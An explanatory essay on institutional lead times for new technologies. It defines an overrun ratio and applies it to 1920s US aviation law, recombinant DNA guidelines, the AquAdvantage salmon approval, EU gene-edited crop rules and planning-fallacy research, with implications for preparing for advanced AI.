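# How long institutions take to prepare for a new technology, and how long they expect to take

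## What being prepared means, and how the time is counted

When a new technology comes into use, governments, standards bodies and employers have to adapt to it. Legislators pass or amend laws, engineers agree on technical specifications, and schools and agencies train people to operate or inspect the new equipment. Those in charge often say beforehand how long this work will take. For example, a parliament gives an agency eighteen months to write a regulation, or a committee publishes a schedule for its drafts. Sociologists and lawyers have studied the delay for about a century, mainly by asking how far institutions fall behind technology. For advanced AI, it is more relevant to compare how long preparation took with how long its planners had allowed. Anyone who wants rules or staff in place by a certain year has to count backwards from that year, and will start too late if such plans usually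 allow too little time.

### Rules, standards and people

Binding rules are laws and the regulations that agencies write under them. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, describes such "hard law" as enforceable through courts or penalties and difficult to change once established. Usually a legislature first passes an act in fairly general terms, and an agency then fills in the details, which requires it to assess what the technology can do and its effects and risks, as Karanai Margan explains in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*. A rule can therefore be late because the legislature never acted, or because it did and the agency did not finish the regulations.

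A technical standard is a document that specifies how to build, measure or test something, so that products from different makers work together or reach the same level of safety. Committees of engineers write most standards, and firms follow them by choice unless a law makes them compulsory. For example, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) developed the Wi-Fi standards, and a separate body, the Wi-Fi Alliance, certifies the products (Brookings, *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*). Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, classes private standards as "soft law", meaning instruments that set expectations which no government directly enforces. Soft law also includes codes of conduct and voluntary guidelines. Soft law is quick to adopt and revise, but careless firms can ignore it.

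Trained people are the inspectors, licensed operators, examiners and engineers needed to carry out a rule. Institutions get them through hiring, courses and practice, and someone must usually decide what they need to know before anyone can teach it.

The three kinds of preparation can finish years apart even when one law starts them all. President Calvin Coolidge signed the *Air Commerce Act*, the first US federal law on the safety of civil flying, on 20 May 1926. The Department of Commerce set up an Aeronautics Branch under William MacCracken, a lawyer who had helped draft the law. According to *William P. MacCracken, Jr.*, a short biography from the branch's successor, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), he issued the first regulations on 31 December 1926, seven months after the signing. The branch announced its first 57 medical examiners of pilots on 28 February 1927, according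 to another FAA history, and issued the first pilot's licence on 6 April. The examiners were already physicians, so the branch only had to appoint them, which is far quicker than training a new profession. The technical standard took longest. Engineers flight-tested a radio navigation beacon between July 1927 and February 1928, and the branch settled on a standard type only in the fiscal year that ended in June 1929, two to three years after the Act.

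### Lead time and the overrun ratio

The *lead time* is the time from a stated starting point to the day a rule, standard or trained workforce is in use. The *assumed lead time* is the one that a law's deadline, an official plan or a public forecast implied at the start. The *actual lead time* is the one that came about. Dividing one by the other gives the *overrun ratio*:

overrun ratio = actual lead time ÷ assumed lead time

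An overrun ratio of 1 means on time, and anything above 1 means late. The regulations of 31 December 1926 gave aircraft owners, pilots and mechanics until 1 March 1927 to apply for licences, which is 60 days. The branch later moved the deadline to 1 May, allowing 121 days in total, so the overrun ratio is 121 ÷ 60, or about 2. The delay here was two months, but the same ratio on a five-year plan would mean a delay of five years, so the ratio should be reported with the delay in months or years.

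Many preparations have not ended yet. Suppose a law allows 24 months for a rule, and after 36 months the agency still has not issued it. The actual lead time so far is 36 months, and the overrun ratio is at least 1.5. Statisticians call such a case *right-censored*, meaning that it had not ended when last observed, so only a lower limit for its length is known. Leaving unfinished cases out would make the average too low, because the slowest preparations are the most likely to be unfinished. Treating them as if they had ended at their present length would also make it too low.

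Some preparations may never end. South Korea's government began a "robot ethics charter" in 2007, and Marchant found in January 2019 that no final version had ever appeared online. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the government was still preparing the charter after more than eleven years or had abandoned it.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The count of preparation time can start at the invention, the first wide use, the first serious harm, or the decision to act. It can end when a legislature adopts a law, when the law takes effect, or when an authority begins to enforce it. The choice of start and end points greatly changes the result, as US aviation shows.

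How long the United States took to prepare for aviation depends on which start and end dates are used. The count could start in 1903, when the Wright brothers flew; in about 1910, when exhibition flying began to bring frequent accidents; in 1918, when the Post Office opened an intercity airmail route; or in September 1925, when a board that President Coolidge had appointed under the banker Dwight Morrow first met to discuss what to do about aviation. It could end in 1926, when the Air Commerce Act was signed; in July 1927, when the grace period for unlicensed operators ran out; or on the last day of 1958, when the Federal Aviation Agency (renamed Administration in 1967) began operating.

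| Clock starts | Act signed, May 1926 | Grace period ends, July 1927 | Federal Aviation Agency opens, December 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, 1903 | 23 years | 24 years | 55 years |
| Exhibition accidents, from about 1910 | 16 years | 17 years | 48 years |
| Intercity airmail, 1918 | 8 years | 9 years | 40 years |
| Morrow Board meets, September 1925 | 8 months | 21 months | 33 years |

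All the figures are correct, though the longest is more than eighty times the shortest. Even what counts as "a dedicated agency" is debatable. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Government Role in Civil Aviation* notes that Congress had already created an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority in 1938, which President Franklin Roosevelt split in two in 1940. If that authority counts, the wait from the first flight was 35 years.

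The spread is similar in finance. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, became possible in about 1998, according to *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]*. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission published rules on 10 June for halting trade in single stocks. The rules took five weeks if counted from the crash, but about twelve years if counted from when the technology became possible.

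The right start and end dates depend on the question. To judge a plan, the time has to be measured from the planner's own start date to the event the planner promised. The time the public went unprotected is better measured from wide use or first harm to enforcement. For deciding when to start preparing for a technology that has not arrived, the useful measure is the time from decision to enforcement, which was 21 months in the aviation case.

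Two further terms divide the long wait before a rule. The *recognition lag* runs from a technical milestone to the first official document that addresses it, and the *response lag* runs from that document to the first binding rule. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed that the Commerce Department license pilots and inspect aircraft, but Congress took no action, according to the chronology *FAA History*. If Wilson's proposal counts as the first document, the recognition lag is 16 years and the response lag is 7. But Congress had founded a committee for aeronautical research in 1915, and a US military board had granted money for a flying machine in 1898, five years before anyone flew one. If the grant counts as addressing powered flight, the recognition lag is minus 5 years and the response lag is 28. The total is 23 years either way, but the split depends on which document is chosen.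 Wilson's proposal is the sensible choice here because it concerned the safety rules that Congress eventually passed.

The aviation industry wanted the 1926 law. Its leaders believed that the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards, according to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*. *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, by the archivist Downs, describes more conflict. Manufacturers distrusted one another, defenders of states' rights feared federal control, and several earlier bills had failed. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation the only industry that favoured its own regulation, which Downs thinks "not quite accurate". The situation changed in 1925, when a law handed airmail to private contractors and so drew large investors into flying. The eight months from the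 first meeting of a board to a signed act came under good conditions, with most of the regulated firms in favour, so they are a poor guide to cases where firms resist. Even with friendly firms, seven years passed between Wilson's proposal and Coolidge's signature.

### Where an assumed lead time comes from

The plainest source of an expected time is a deadline in law. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the new agency to begin work 60 days after its first head was appointed. According to the FAA, Elwood Quesada took the post on 1 November and the agency opened on 31 December, exactly 60 days later, so the overrun ratio was 1. However, a legal deadline may not reflect how long anyone expects the work to take, because legislators sometimes set one to put pressure on an agency.

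Official plans are another source. In May 1957 Edward Curtis, a special assistant to President Dwight Eisenhower, recommended creating an independent aviation agency by 1959, according to *Air Law*, a contemporary law-review note. If "by 1959" means before the year began, the agency met the plan with a day to spare. But accidents hurried the work along, so the timing is not evidence of the planner's foresight. Two airliners had collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing 128 people, a disaster Eisenhower recalled in a 1958 message to Congress. Two more collisions, each between a military and a civil aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958. Eisenhower asked for a law creating the agency on 13 June, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, and signed it 71 days later.

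Standards bodies also publish plans. Marchant reported in January 2019 that the IEEE had approved work on fourteen standards for the ethics and governance of AI and planned to finish them all by the end of 2021. The IEEE therefore expected the work to take about three more years from that date.

Public forecasts are often too vague to use. Marchant, for example, predicted that there would be no comprehensive traditional regulation of AI "for some time", unless a disaster provoked it. This forecast gives no number of years to divide by.

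The last source is the belief that existing law is enough. In 2016 a White House science council advised against sweeping rules for AI (Chesterman, 2023), and in April 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords called blanket AI-specific regulation inappropriate at that stage. People who hold this view in effect assume a lead time of zero, because they see nothing to build. The overrun ratio is then undefined, because it would mean dividing by zero, and only the actual lead time can be recorded. Any average of the ratios therefore leaves out the cases in which officials saw no need to prepare, and some of the longest waits may be among them.

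### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the delay its first well-known name, "cultural lag", in 1922. He argued that material conditions such as machines and factories tend to change first, and that the laws and customs fitted to them change later, after a period of maladjustment. His main test was compensation for injured workers. He applied the 1913 death rate of male industrial workers, about one in a thousand, to the 3.5 million men in such work in 1870, and estimated about 3,500 deaths in that year. He judged that the country already needed compensation laws then, even if the actual rate was half as high. No American state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, and most of the industrial states had one by the end of 1915. Ogburn put the lag at about half a century.

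Ogburn attributed the wait to state legislatures that met only every second year, and to one class needing a change that the whole society had to make. The remedy was already known, since Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884. As with aviation, most of the time passed before the decision. Once the first states had acted, 42 of the 48 had laws in force within about a decade.

*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that the idea stayed popular into the 1950s, although critics called it subjective. The criticism is reasonable, because Ogburn's starting point was anywhere between 1850 and 1870 and depended on a judgement about when the laws *should* have come.

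In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma. Early on, people can still control a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. "By the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", he wrote, in a passage Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. They complain that most writers who cite the dilemma leave out his recommendations for living with ignorance, which were to keep several technical options open, prefer many small installations to a few huge ones, and choose designs whose errors are cheap to correct.

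*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, draws on forty years of experience to argue against the strongest form of the Collingridge dilemma, which would make good regulation impossible. Regulators need not wait to understand a new technology if it does harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant, as is often the case. Civil aviation became very safe because engineers and operators built precaution into equipment, procedures and training. Control of pollution from cars came late but largely caught up. The article counts late regulation as a success only if it catches up before any sudden or irreversible damage happens.

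The legal scholar Gary Marchant gave the delay its current name, the *pacing problem*, in work that Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) traces to 2011. He argued that technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down, so some technologies fall under obsolete rules and others under none. In 2019 he applied this to AI, adding that it cuts across industries and agencies, that its risks are uncertain, and that governments fear losing ground to foreign competitors if they regulate first.

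The pacing problem is that law trails technology, while the overrun ratio compares how long an institution takes with how long it expected to take. An agency can finish a ten-year plan on schedule and still be behind because the technology has changed so much. Another can take three times as long as it promised and still be early. Evidence that law trails technology therefore doesn't show that planners misjudge their own speed. Showing that requires cases where someone gave an expected completion date.

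A lead time counts only the wait for the first version of a rule, and a rule does not stay adequate once it is in use. Bennett Moses, a law professor writing in 2007, argued that laws drafted in "technology-neutral" language may handle existing technologies properly but fail as technology changes, and that the remedy is to have institutions that can keep the law up to date. When the Federal Aviation Agency opened at the start of the jet age, it inherited decades-old safety standards for flight operations, maintenance and pilot fitness.

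## Genetic engineering, 1973 to 2026: quick rules for laboratories, slow rules for products

Genetic engineering got its first rules quickly. In February 1975 scientists at a conference in California agreed on how to contain their experiments, and sixteen months later a US agency published detailed guidelines for laboratories. Rules for selling the products took much longer. The makers of one engineered salmon approached regulators in 1995, and the fish reached American buyers in 2021. The European Union's rules for gene-edited crops will not apply until 2028.

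### From the first experiments to the guidelines

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a researcher has joined from two sources, usually to move a gene from one organism into another. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two biologists in California, showed an easy way to make it. They took two small rings of bacterial DNA that each carried resistance to a different antibiotic, cut them with an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends, joined them, and put the result into the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

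Some biologists were already uneasy. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack had telephoned Paul Berg of Stanford University to object to an experiment in which Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Berg postponed this step that autumn, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, during most of the events that followed.

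Boyer described the new method at a scientific meeting in June 1973. On the last morning the participants voted, after about half an hour, to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy gave the task to Berg, whose committee met for one day in April 1974 and published its answer in July. The committee asked scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and on splicing in DNA from animal viruses. It also asked the NIH to appoint an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

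The NIH set up its committee in October 1974, and the meeting opened at the Asilomar conference centre on 24 February 1975. It drew 155 people, 21 of them from the news media (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). The organisers drafted a statement during the last night, and the participants argued over it until lunch. They agreed, with four or five hands raised against, that most experiments could resume under containment. This was to be both physical, using secure laboratories, and biological, using weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside them. The NIH committee first met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, seven months after the public call for a pause.

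The detailed guidelines took another sixteen months. The Asilomar scientists asked their colleagues to follow the statement until national bodies had written their own codes, but gave no date for those codes. The NIH committee discussed a first draft in July 1975 and rewrote it, and most of the scientists who then commented called the new version too lax. A second subcommittee revised it again. In December the committee compared the three versions and voted on them item by item.

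On 5 December the members thought they had finished the country's rules, and their chairman, DeWitt Stetten, telephoned Fredrickson to tell him. Stetten returned to tell them that Fredrickson wanted a public hearing on the rules. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* points out that no law required a hearing, but he thought it was the only way to calm a growing dispute. The hearing in February 1976 and the consultations after it took six and a half months, about two-fifths of the total time.

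Fredrickson also saved time by not waiting for an environmental impact statement, which US law required before any federal action that might significantly affect the environment. The NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976 and completed the statement in October 1977. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) justified this order on the ground that hazardous organisms were more likely to escape without guidelines. If the NIH had completed the statement first, the guidelines would have come after thirty-two months instead of sixteen.

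The speed owed more to the size and funding of the field than to leniency, since the guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar terms, according to NIH (1976). Relatively few laboratories did this work, and many of their leaders had been at Asilomar. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that the NIH paid for the vast majority of the projects and could withhold its money. Its guidelines therefore had force without an act of Congress. Researchers had also voluntarily stopped the most worrying experiments, which protected the public while the committee worked and gave the scientists a strong reason to want the guidelines finished. These conditions were unusual, which matters for proposals to use Asilomar as a model for AI.

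Changing the guidelines took longer than writing them. Fredrickson judged that they needed revision within six months, partly because too few experts on infection had been consulted, who knew how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. The committee began the revision in January 1977, and the new version took effect two years later, on 2 January 1979. The first version had no procedure for amending it. By then environmental groups and the staff of the cabinet secretary who oversaw the NIH also wanted a say in every change.

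The 1979 version of the NIH guidelines included an amendment procedure, and revisions came faster after that. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists three complete reissues between January 1980 and July 1981. The last exempted research with the standard laboratory strain, which about 80 percent of studies used.

### The law that Congress did not pass

At first the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH money. Other federal agencies soon agreed to apply them to the research they funded, but private companies followed them voluntarily. Many people expected Congress to make them binding on companies too. "Doomsday", a 1977 report in *Time*, called federal legislation "impending" and predicted that it would cover industrial laboratories.

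Members introduced twelve bills in the Congress of 1977 and 1978. Some would have licensed researchers and laboratories, and others would have stopped the research until someone had assessed the risks. One bill in each house got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. Another bill failed in 1980. Fredrickson writes that scientists and their organisations lobbied hard and that legislators' enthusiasm cooled. The evidence was also changing, since a workshop in June 1977 had concluded that the laboratory strain was very unlikely to become dangerous.

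Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, did pass an ordinance in February 1977, less than eight months after the NIH guidelines appeared. The city council had earlier obtained a moratorium on the riskier work and appointed a board of eight citizens to study the question. The ordinance's standards were only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

The forecast of a federal law was wrong, and calling the law late would be misleading because Congress never passed one. By the time Congress might have acted, the guidelines were working and the danger looked smaller. A tally of lead times for finished laws would omit this case, in which the wait ended because a law no longer seemed necessary.

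### Old laws for new products

By the mid-1980s companies wanted to sell engineered organisms and release them outdoors. The NIH guidelines had originally prohibited deliberate release, and the NIH, as a research funder, had no general power over commerce. The White House responded on 26 June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Its premise was that existing laws would mostly suffice, because a product's risk depends on its characteristics and not on how it was made. The framework divided regulation among the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

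The plan required no new laws from Congress, but the agencies still had to explain how the old ones applied. The USDA issued regulations for engineered plants in June 1987, one year after the plan. The EPA took almost eleven years to finish its rule for industrial microbes and fifteen for its rule on plants that produce their own pesticides. The FDA took twenty-two and a half years to publish final guidance on engineered animals, in January 2009. The agencies also had trouble coordinating. Fredrickson reports that in 1990 the EPA was refusing to attend the committee set up for that purpose until it was reformed.

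The premise was partly right. The FDA cleared a slow-softening tomato in 1994, and the EPA registered the first insect-resistant crops in 1995, six years before it finished the rule that covered them. Officials could decide single cases under the old laws when the product resembled something they already handled, which engineered animals did not.

### The AquAdvantage salmon

The AquAdvantage salmon is an Atlantic salmon with a growth-hormone gene from the Chinook salmon. DNA from another fish, the ocean pout, keeps the gene active all year, so the salmon reaches market size in roughly half the usual time. Researchers in Newfoundland made the first ones in 1989. The company now called AquaBounty opened a file with the FDA in 1995. The agency treated the inserted DNA as a veterinary drug because it changes how the animal's body works.

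| Stage | Dates | Length | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First file to final guidance | Sept 1995 to Jan 2009 | 13 years 4 months | Missing rules; the company's own testing |
| Guidance to public hearing | Jan 2009 to Sept 2010 | 1 year 8 months | Review |
| Hearing to draft environmental assessment | Sept 2010 to Dec 2012 | 2 years 3 months | Review, then politics |
| Draft assessment to approval | Dec 2012 to Nov 2015 | 2 years 11 months | Review, public comment and politics |
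| Approval to end of import ban | Nov 2015 to Mar 2019 | 3 years 4 months | Politics; a missing labelling rule |
| End of ban to first US sale | Mar 2019 to May 2021 | 2 years 2 months | Growing the fish; the pandemic |

The FDA published the guidance that ended the first stage as a draft in September 2008 and in final form the following January. It is hard to say how much of the thirteen years was due to the lack of guidance, because AquaBounty was still producing safety studies for much of that time. But in February 2009, three weeks after the final guidance, the FDA approved a goat engineered to produce a medicine in its milk, its first approval of any engineered animal. The timing suggests that the agency had been unwilling to approve engineered animals until it had published its procedure.

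FDA staff had concluded by the September 2010 hearing that the salmon was as safe to eat as other Atlantic salmon, and the approval five years later rested on the same conclusion. The environmental question took longer and became political. In June 2011 the House of Representatives voted to deny the FDA money for approving the fish, but the measure did not become law. The agency's draft environmental assessment is dated 4 May 2012, but the agency did not release it until late December. The journalist Jon Entine reported at the time that the White House had held it back.

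The FDA approved the fish on 19 November 2015, but within a month Congress passed a spending law that made the agency block imports of the salmon until it had decided how sellers must label the fish. This kept the salmon off the American market because AquaBounty produced its eggs in Canada. Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, a state with a large wild-salmon industry, had pressed for the provision. Canadians began eating the salmon in 2017. The FDA lifted the ban in March 2019, after the USDA had issued a general labelling rule for engineered food.

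A federal court ruled in November 2020 that the FDA had not properly examined what would happen if the salmon escaped and established themselves in the wild, but left the approval in place. The salmon first went on sale in the US in May 2021. In December 2024 AquaBounty announced that it was closing its last fish farm.

### Gene-edited crops

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place, often without leaving any DNA from another species. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) dates CRISPR, the best-known tool, to 2012. The USDA regulations of 1987 and the EU law on genetically modified organisms, adopted in 2001, were not written with gene editing in mind, and they led to opposite results. In April 2016 the USDA told a researcher at Pennsylvania State University that a mushroom edited to brown more slowly fell outside its regulations,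 because it contained no DNA from a plant pest. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the EU law covered gene-edited organisms. Plants that breeders had altered with radiation or chemicals stayed exempt because of their long safety record.

In November 2019, EU governments asked the European Commission to study the problem by 30 April 2021. The Commission published the study on 29 April and proposed a new law on 5 July 2023. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in December 2025 (The Brussels Times, *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, 2026), and the two institutions adopted the regulation on 17 June 2026.

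The regulation divides plants into two categories. Plants in the first are equivalent to what conventional breeding could produce, and are exempt from the rules on genetically modified organisms once an authority has verified their status. Plants in the second have more complex changes and remain under those rules, with some adaptations. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover all of these plants until then. Regnault-Roger and colleagues point out that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no separate regulatory route.

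A coalition of 30 farming and food organisations spoke of "over eight years" of negotiations, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Adoption in fact came just under eight years after the court ruling, and legislators had a proposal to work on for just under three of those years. The new rules will apply almost ten years after the ruling.

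The USDA also tried to replace its old regulations. It proposed a revision in 2008 and withdrew it in 2015, then proposed another in January 2017 and withdrew that one in November. Its third attempt became a final rule in May 2020 and exempted plants with edits that conventional breeding could have achieved. On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down because the department had not adequately justified its exemptions, and the older regulations came back into force. The department had spent eleven and a half years producing a rule that lasted four and a half, and preparation that had seemed complete in 2020 had to start again.

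### Whether the delay was caution or waste

In 1975 nobody could estimate the risks well, because the experiments that would have measured them were the ones in dispute. Fredrickson held that such uncertainty is a compelling reason for caution, and a regulator who accepts the Collingridge dilemma would agree that restraint is easiest at that stage. Products deserve a slower review than experiments in a sealed room, because nobody can recall a fish that has bred in the wild or a crop that has crossed with neighbouring plants. The court in 2020 thought that even the FDA's long review had not fully addressed this risk. Some critics consider the new European law too permissive despite the years spent on it. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reported the charge that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders".

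Critics who call the delay wasteful can point out that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared by 1991, though Fredrickson warned against judging the conference by knowledge its participants did not have. The salmon is better evidence for their view, because the import ban concerned labels and held up the fish for more than three years although the FDA had already found it safe. A long wait also costs a small company money before it has anything to sell, and can discourage others from trying.

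Both sides are right about different parts of the delay. The pause of 1974 and 1975 made the research somewhat safer because it gave scientists time to design weaker bacteria and agree on containment. The three stages of the salmon's review between the guidance and the approval took six years and ten months. Even if all of that time was spent on caution, it is little more than a quarter of the total. Some of the earlier thirteen years went into useful testing, but waiting for the FDA to describe its own procedure did not make the salmon safer.

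### Planned and actual times

Only a few of these preparations had a stated date.

| Task and starting point | Assumed lead time | Actual lead time | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| International meeting on DNA hazards, from July 1974 | Until "early" 1975 | 7 months | About 1 |
| EU study of gene editing, from November 2019 | 18 months | 18 months | 1 |
| US labelling rule for engineered food, from July 2016 | 24 months | 29 months | 1.2 |
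| FDA decision on the salmon, from the September 2010 hearing | 6 months | 62 months | About 10 |
| EU rules for gene-edited plants in use, from July 2026 | 24 months | Unfinished | Not yet known |

The salmon's ratio is approximate. The law gives the FDA 180 days after filing to decide on an animal drug application, but the applicant can agree to more time, and AquaBounty submitted its evidence in parts. The other three finished tasks, all narrow jobs that the responsible body had already accepted, ended on time or a few months late. The table omits the longest waits in this field, for guidance on engineered animals and for a lasting replacement of the 1987 plant regulations, because no one had set a date for them at the start.

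The EU rules are due to apply in mid-July 2028, which leaves little room for delay. Under the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, officials are to draft the detailed requirements in 2027 and adopt them in the first quarter of 2028. Parliament and the member states then have two months to object to the act that sets out how to verify first-category plants, and they can extend this by two more. If the Commission adopted that act on 31 March and they used the full four months, the period would end on 31 July, two weeks after the rules are due to apply. The European Food Safety Authority, which advises on the science, can finish its guidance for applicants only after the Commission has adopted the requirements. The Commission met one of its first milestones when it opened its call for evidence on 31 August 2026.

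## Research on missed deadlines, 1979 to 2026: why plans run short

Officials often draw up timetables that leave little room for anything to go wrong, as the European Commission has done for gene-edited plants. Psychologists began to explain this habit in the 1970s by comparing how long people expected their own tasks to take with how long the tasks actually took. Lawyers and political scientists have since measured how long public bodies take to write rules and how often they meet legal deadlines, which US agencies miss about half the time.

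### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term *planning fallacy* in *Intuitive Prediction*, a paper they wrote for a US defence research agency in 1977 and published in 1979. The term means the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even when one knows that similar tasks have run late. Their example was scientists and writers, who keep underestimating how long their projects will take despite long experience of missing their own schedules.

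Kahneman and Tversky traced the error to the information people use. A planner can look at the particulars of the project, such as its staff and its list of steps, or at how long similar projects took. Most people look at the particulars, which Kahneman and Tversky called the "internal approach", and this makes their estimates too short. A building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or spells of unusual weather. Each of these is unlikely, but the chance that at least one will happen may be large. Planners who know this often add some spare time, but they adjust their first estimate too little. Wishful thinking can contribute, though the error often occurs even when people are penalized for estimating too low.

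*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) compared predicted and actual thesis submission dates for 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. An interviewer telephoned the students in the last semester of their honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The students also gave dates for if everything went as well as it possibly could and for if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

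| Forecast | Predicted days (average) | Actual days (average) | Overrun ratio | Students who finished by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 2.0 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 1.1 | 48.7% |

Fewer than half of the students finished even by the worst-case date they had given. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, when the researchers stopped checking, so the true ratios are almost certainly higher. Students who predicted a longer time usually did take longer (the correlation was 0.77), but nearly all the students finished later than they had predicted.

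In a second study, everyday tasks also took longer than predicted. School assignments took 10.7 days on average against a predicted 5.8, and chores such as mending a bicycle took 9.2 days against 5.0. Participants who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were as optimistic as those who did not know, which suggests that participants were not merely trying to make a good impression.

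In a third study, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. About 71 percent of their thoughts concerned their plans for the task, 3 percent possible problems, and 7 percent their own past experience. When the researchers asked about earlier projects that had run late, the students tended to blame outside or temporary causes, which made the past seem irrelevant. Mentioning the past was not enough to make a forecast more accurate, but in a further experiment the optimism disappeared when the researchers told participants to connect their past experience with the new prediction. People who predicted someone else's finishing time overestimated it.

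These were individuals with tasks lasting days or weeks, while organisations spend years on a new rule. Buehler and colleagues also described some public works. Canada promised British Columbia a railway within 10 years and took 14, an overrun ratio of 1.4. The Sydney Opera House took 16 years instead of about 6, and the roof of Montreal's Olympic stadium took 20 instead of 7, both ratios of nearly 3. They picked these cases because the delays were notorious, so the ratios do not describe typical projects. Promoters of public works may also deliberately understate the time to win approval.

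### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction that later writers named *reference class forecasting*. Their version has five steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past cases with known outcomes.
2. Find the average outcome in that class, and how widely the outcomes vary.
3. Make an ordinary estimate for the new case, using everything known about it.
4. Judge how well such estimates have matched outcomes before, as a correlation between 0 (no relation) and 1 (a perfect match).
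5. Move the estimate towards the class average, and move it further if the correlation is low.

The last step follows a formula:

corrected estimate = class average + correlation × (ordinary estimate − class average)

Suppose an agency expects to finish a rule in 36 months, similar rules have taken 93 months on average, and the correlation is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 93 + 0.6 × (36 − 93), or about 59 months.

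The formula corrects estimates that are too extreme for the evidence behind them, but it can leave some general optimism uncorrected. The Waterloo students' forecasts correlated highly with the results but were still three weeks too short on average. Kahneman and Tversky suggested another remedy, asking by what percentage similar projects had overrun. Percentages also make it easier to compare projects in different fields, because absolute costs and lengths vary widely.

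Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, developed a simplified version, which the Project Management Institute describes in *Planning for the planning fallacy*. A forecaster collects the overruns of past projects, sorts them, and lengthens the new plan by an overrun chosen according to how much risk of finishing late the planner will accept. Suppose ten past rules had overrun ratios of 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.6 and 4.0, and a new plan allows 24 months. Half of the ratios are below about 1.4, so allowing 34 months gives an even chance of finishing on time. A planner who wants an 80% chance would multiply by 2.0 and allow 48 months. The method works whether past planners were mistaken or dishonest, because it uses only their promised and actual completion times.

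*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, covers more than 16,000 projects, from dams to computer systems. Only 8.5 percent met both their budget and their schedule. The figure does not show how many met their schedule regardless of budget, and few of the projects resembled writing a regulation.

Choosing the reference class is the hardest part. A broad class supplies more cases, but they may have little in common with the new one, while a narrow class may contain too few to show the full range of outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions, such as when a cure for leukaemia will be found, have almost no useful precedents. Preparing for a new technology has more, because agencies have written thousands of rules, even if the technology itself may be unlike anything before it.

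### How long US rules take

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, studied how long the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) takes to write workplace rules. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant rules that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. These rules took 93 months on average from the first public notice to the final rule, and ranged from 15 months to about 19 years. A quarter took ten years or more, according to GAO testimony in EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. The average would be higher if it included unfinished rules, such as one on silica dust that OSHA had been working on since 1997.

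Officials and outside experts gave GAO three main reasons for the delays: a growing number of required procedures, changes in the agency's priorities, and demanding courts. The courts expect OSHA to show, industry by industry, that employers have the technical means to comply and can afford it. Staff must visit workplaces to gather the evidence, usually with the employer's permission. If they also survey an industry, they need at least a year to prepare the questions and get the White House budget office to approve them. Skipping such work risks defeat in court, as happened with OSHA's fastest rule, a 15-month update of limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances.

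OSHA takes longer than most agencies to adopt rules. It takes about 50 percent longer than the EPA and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012).

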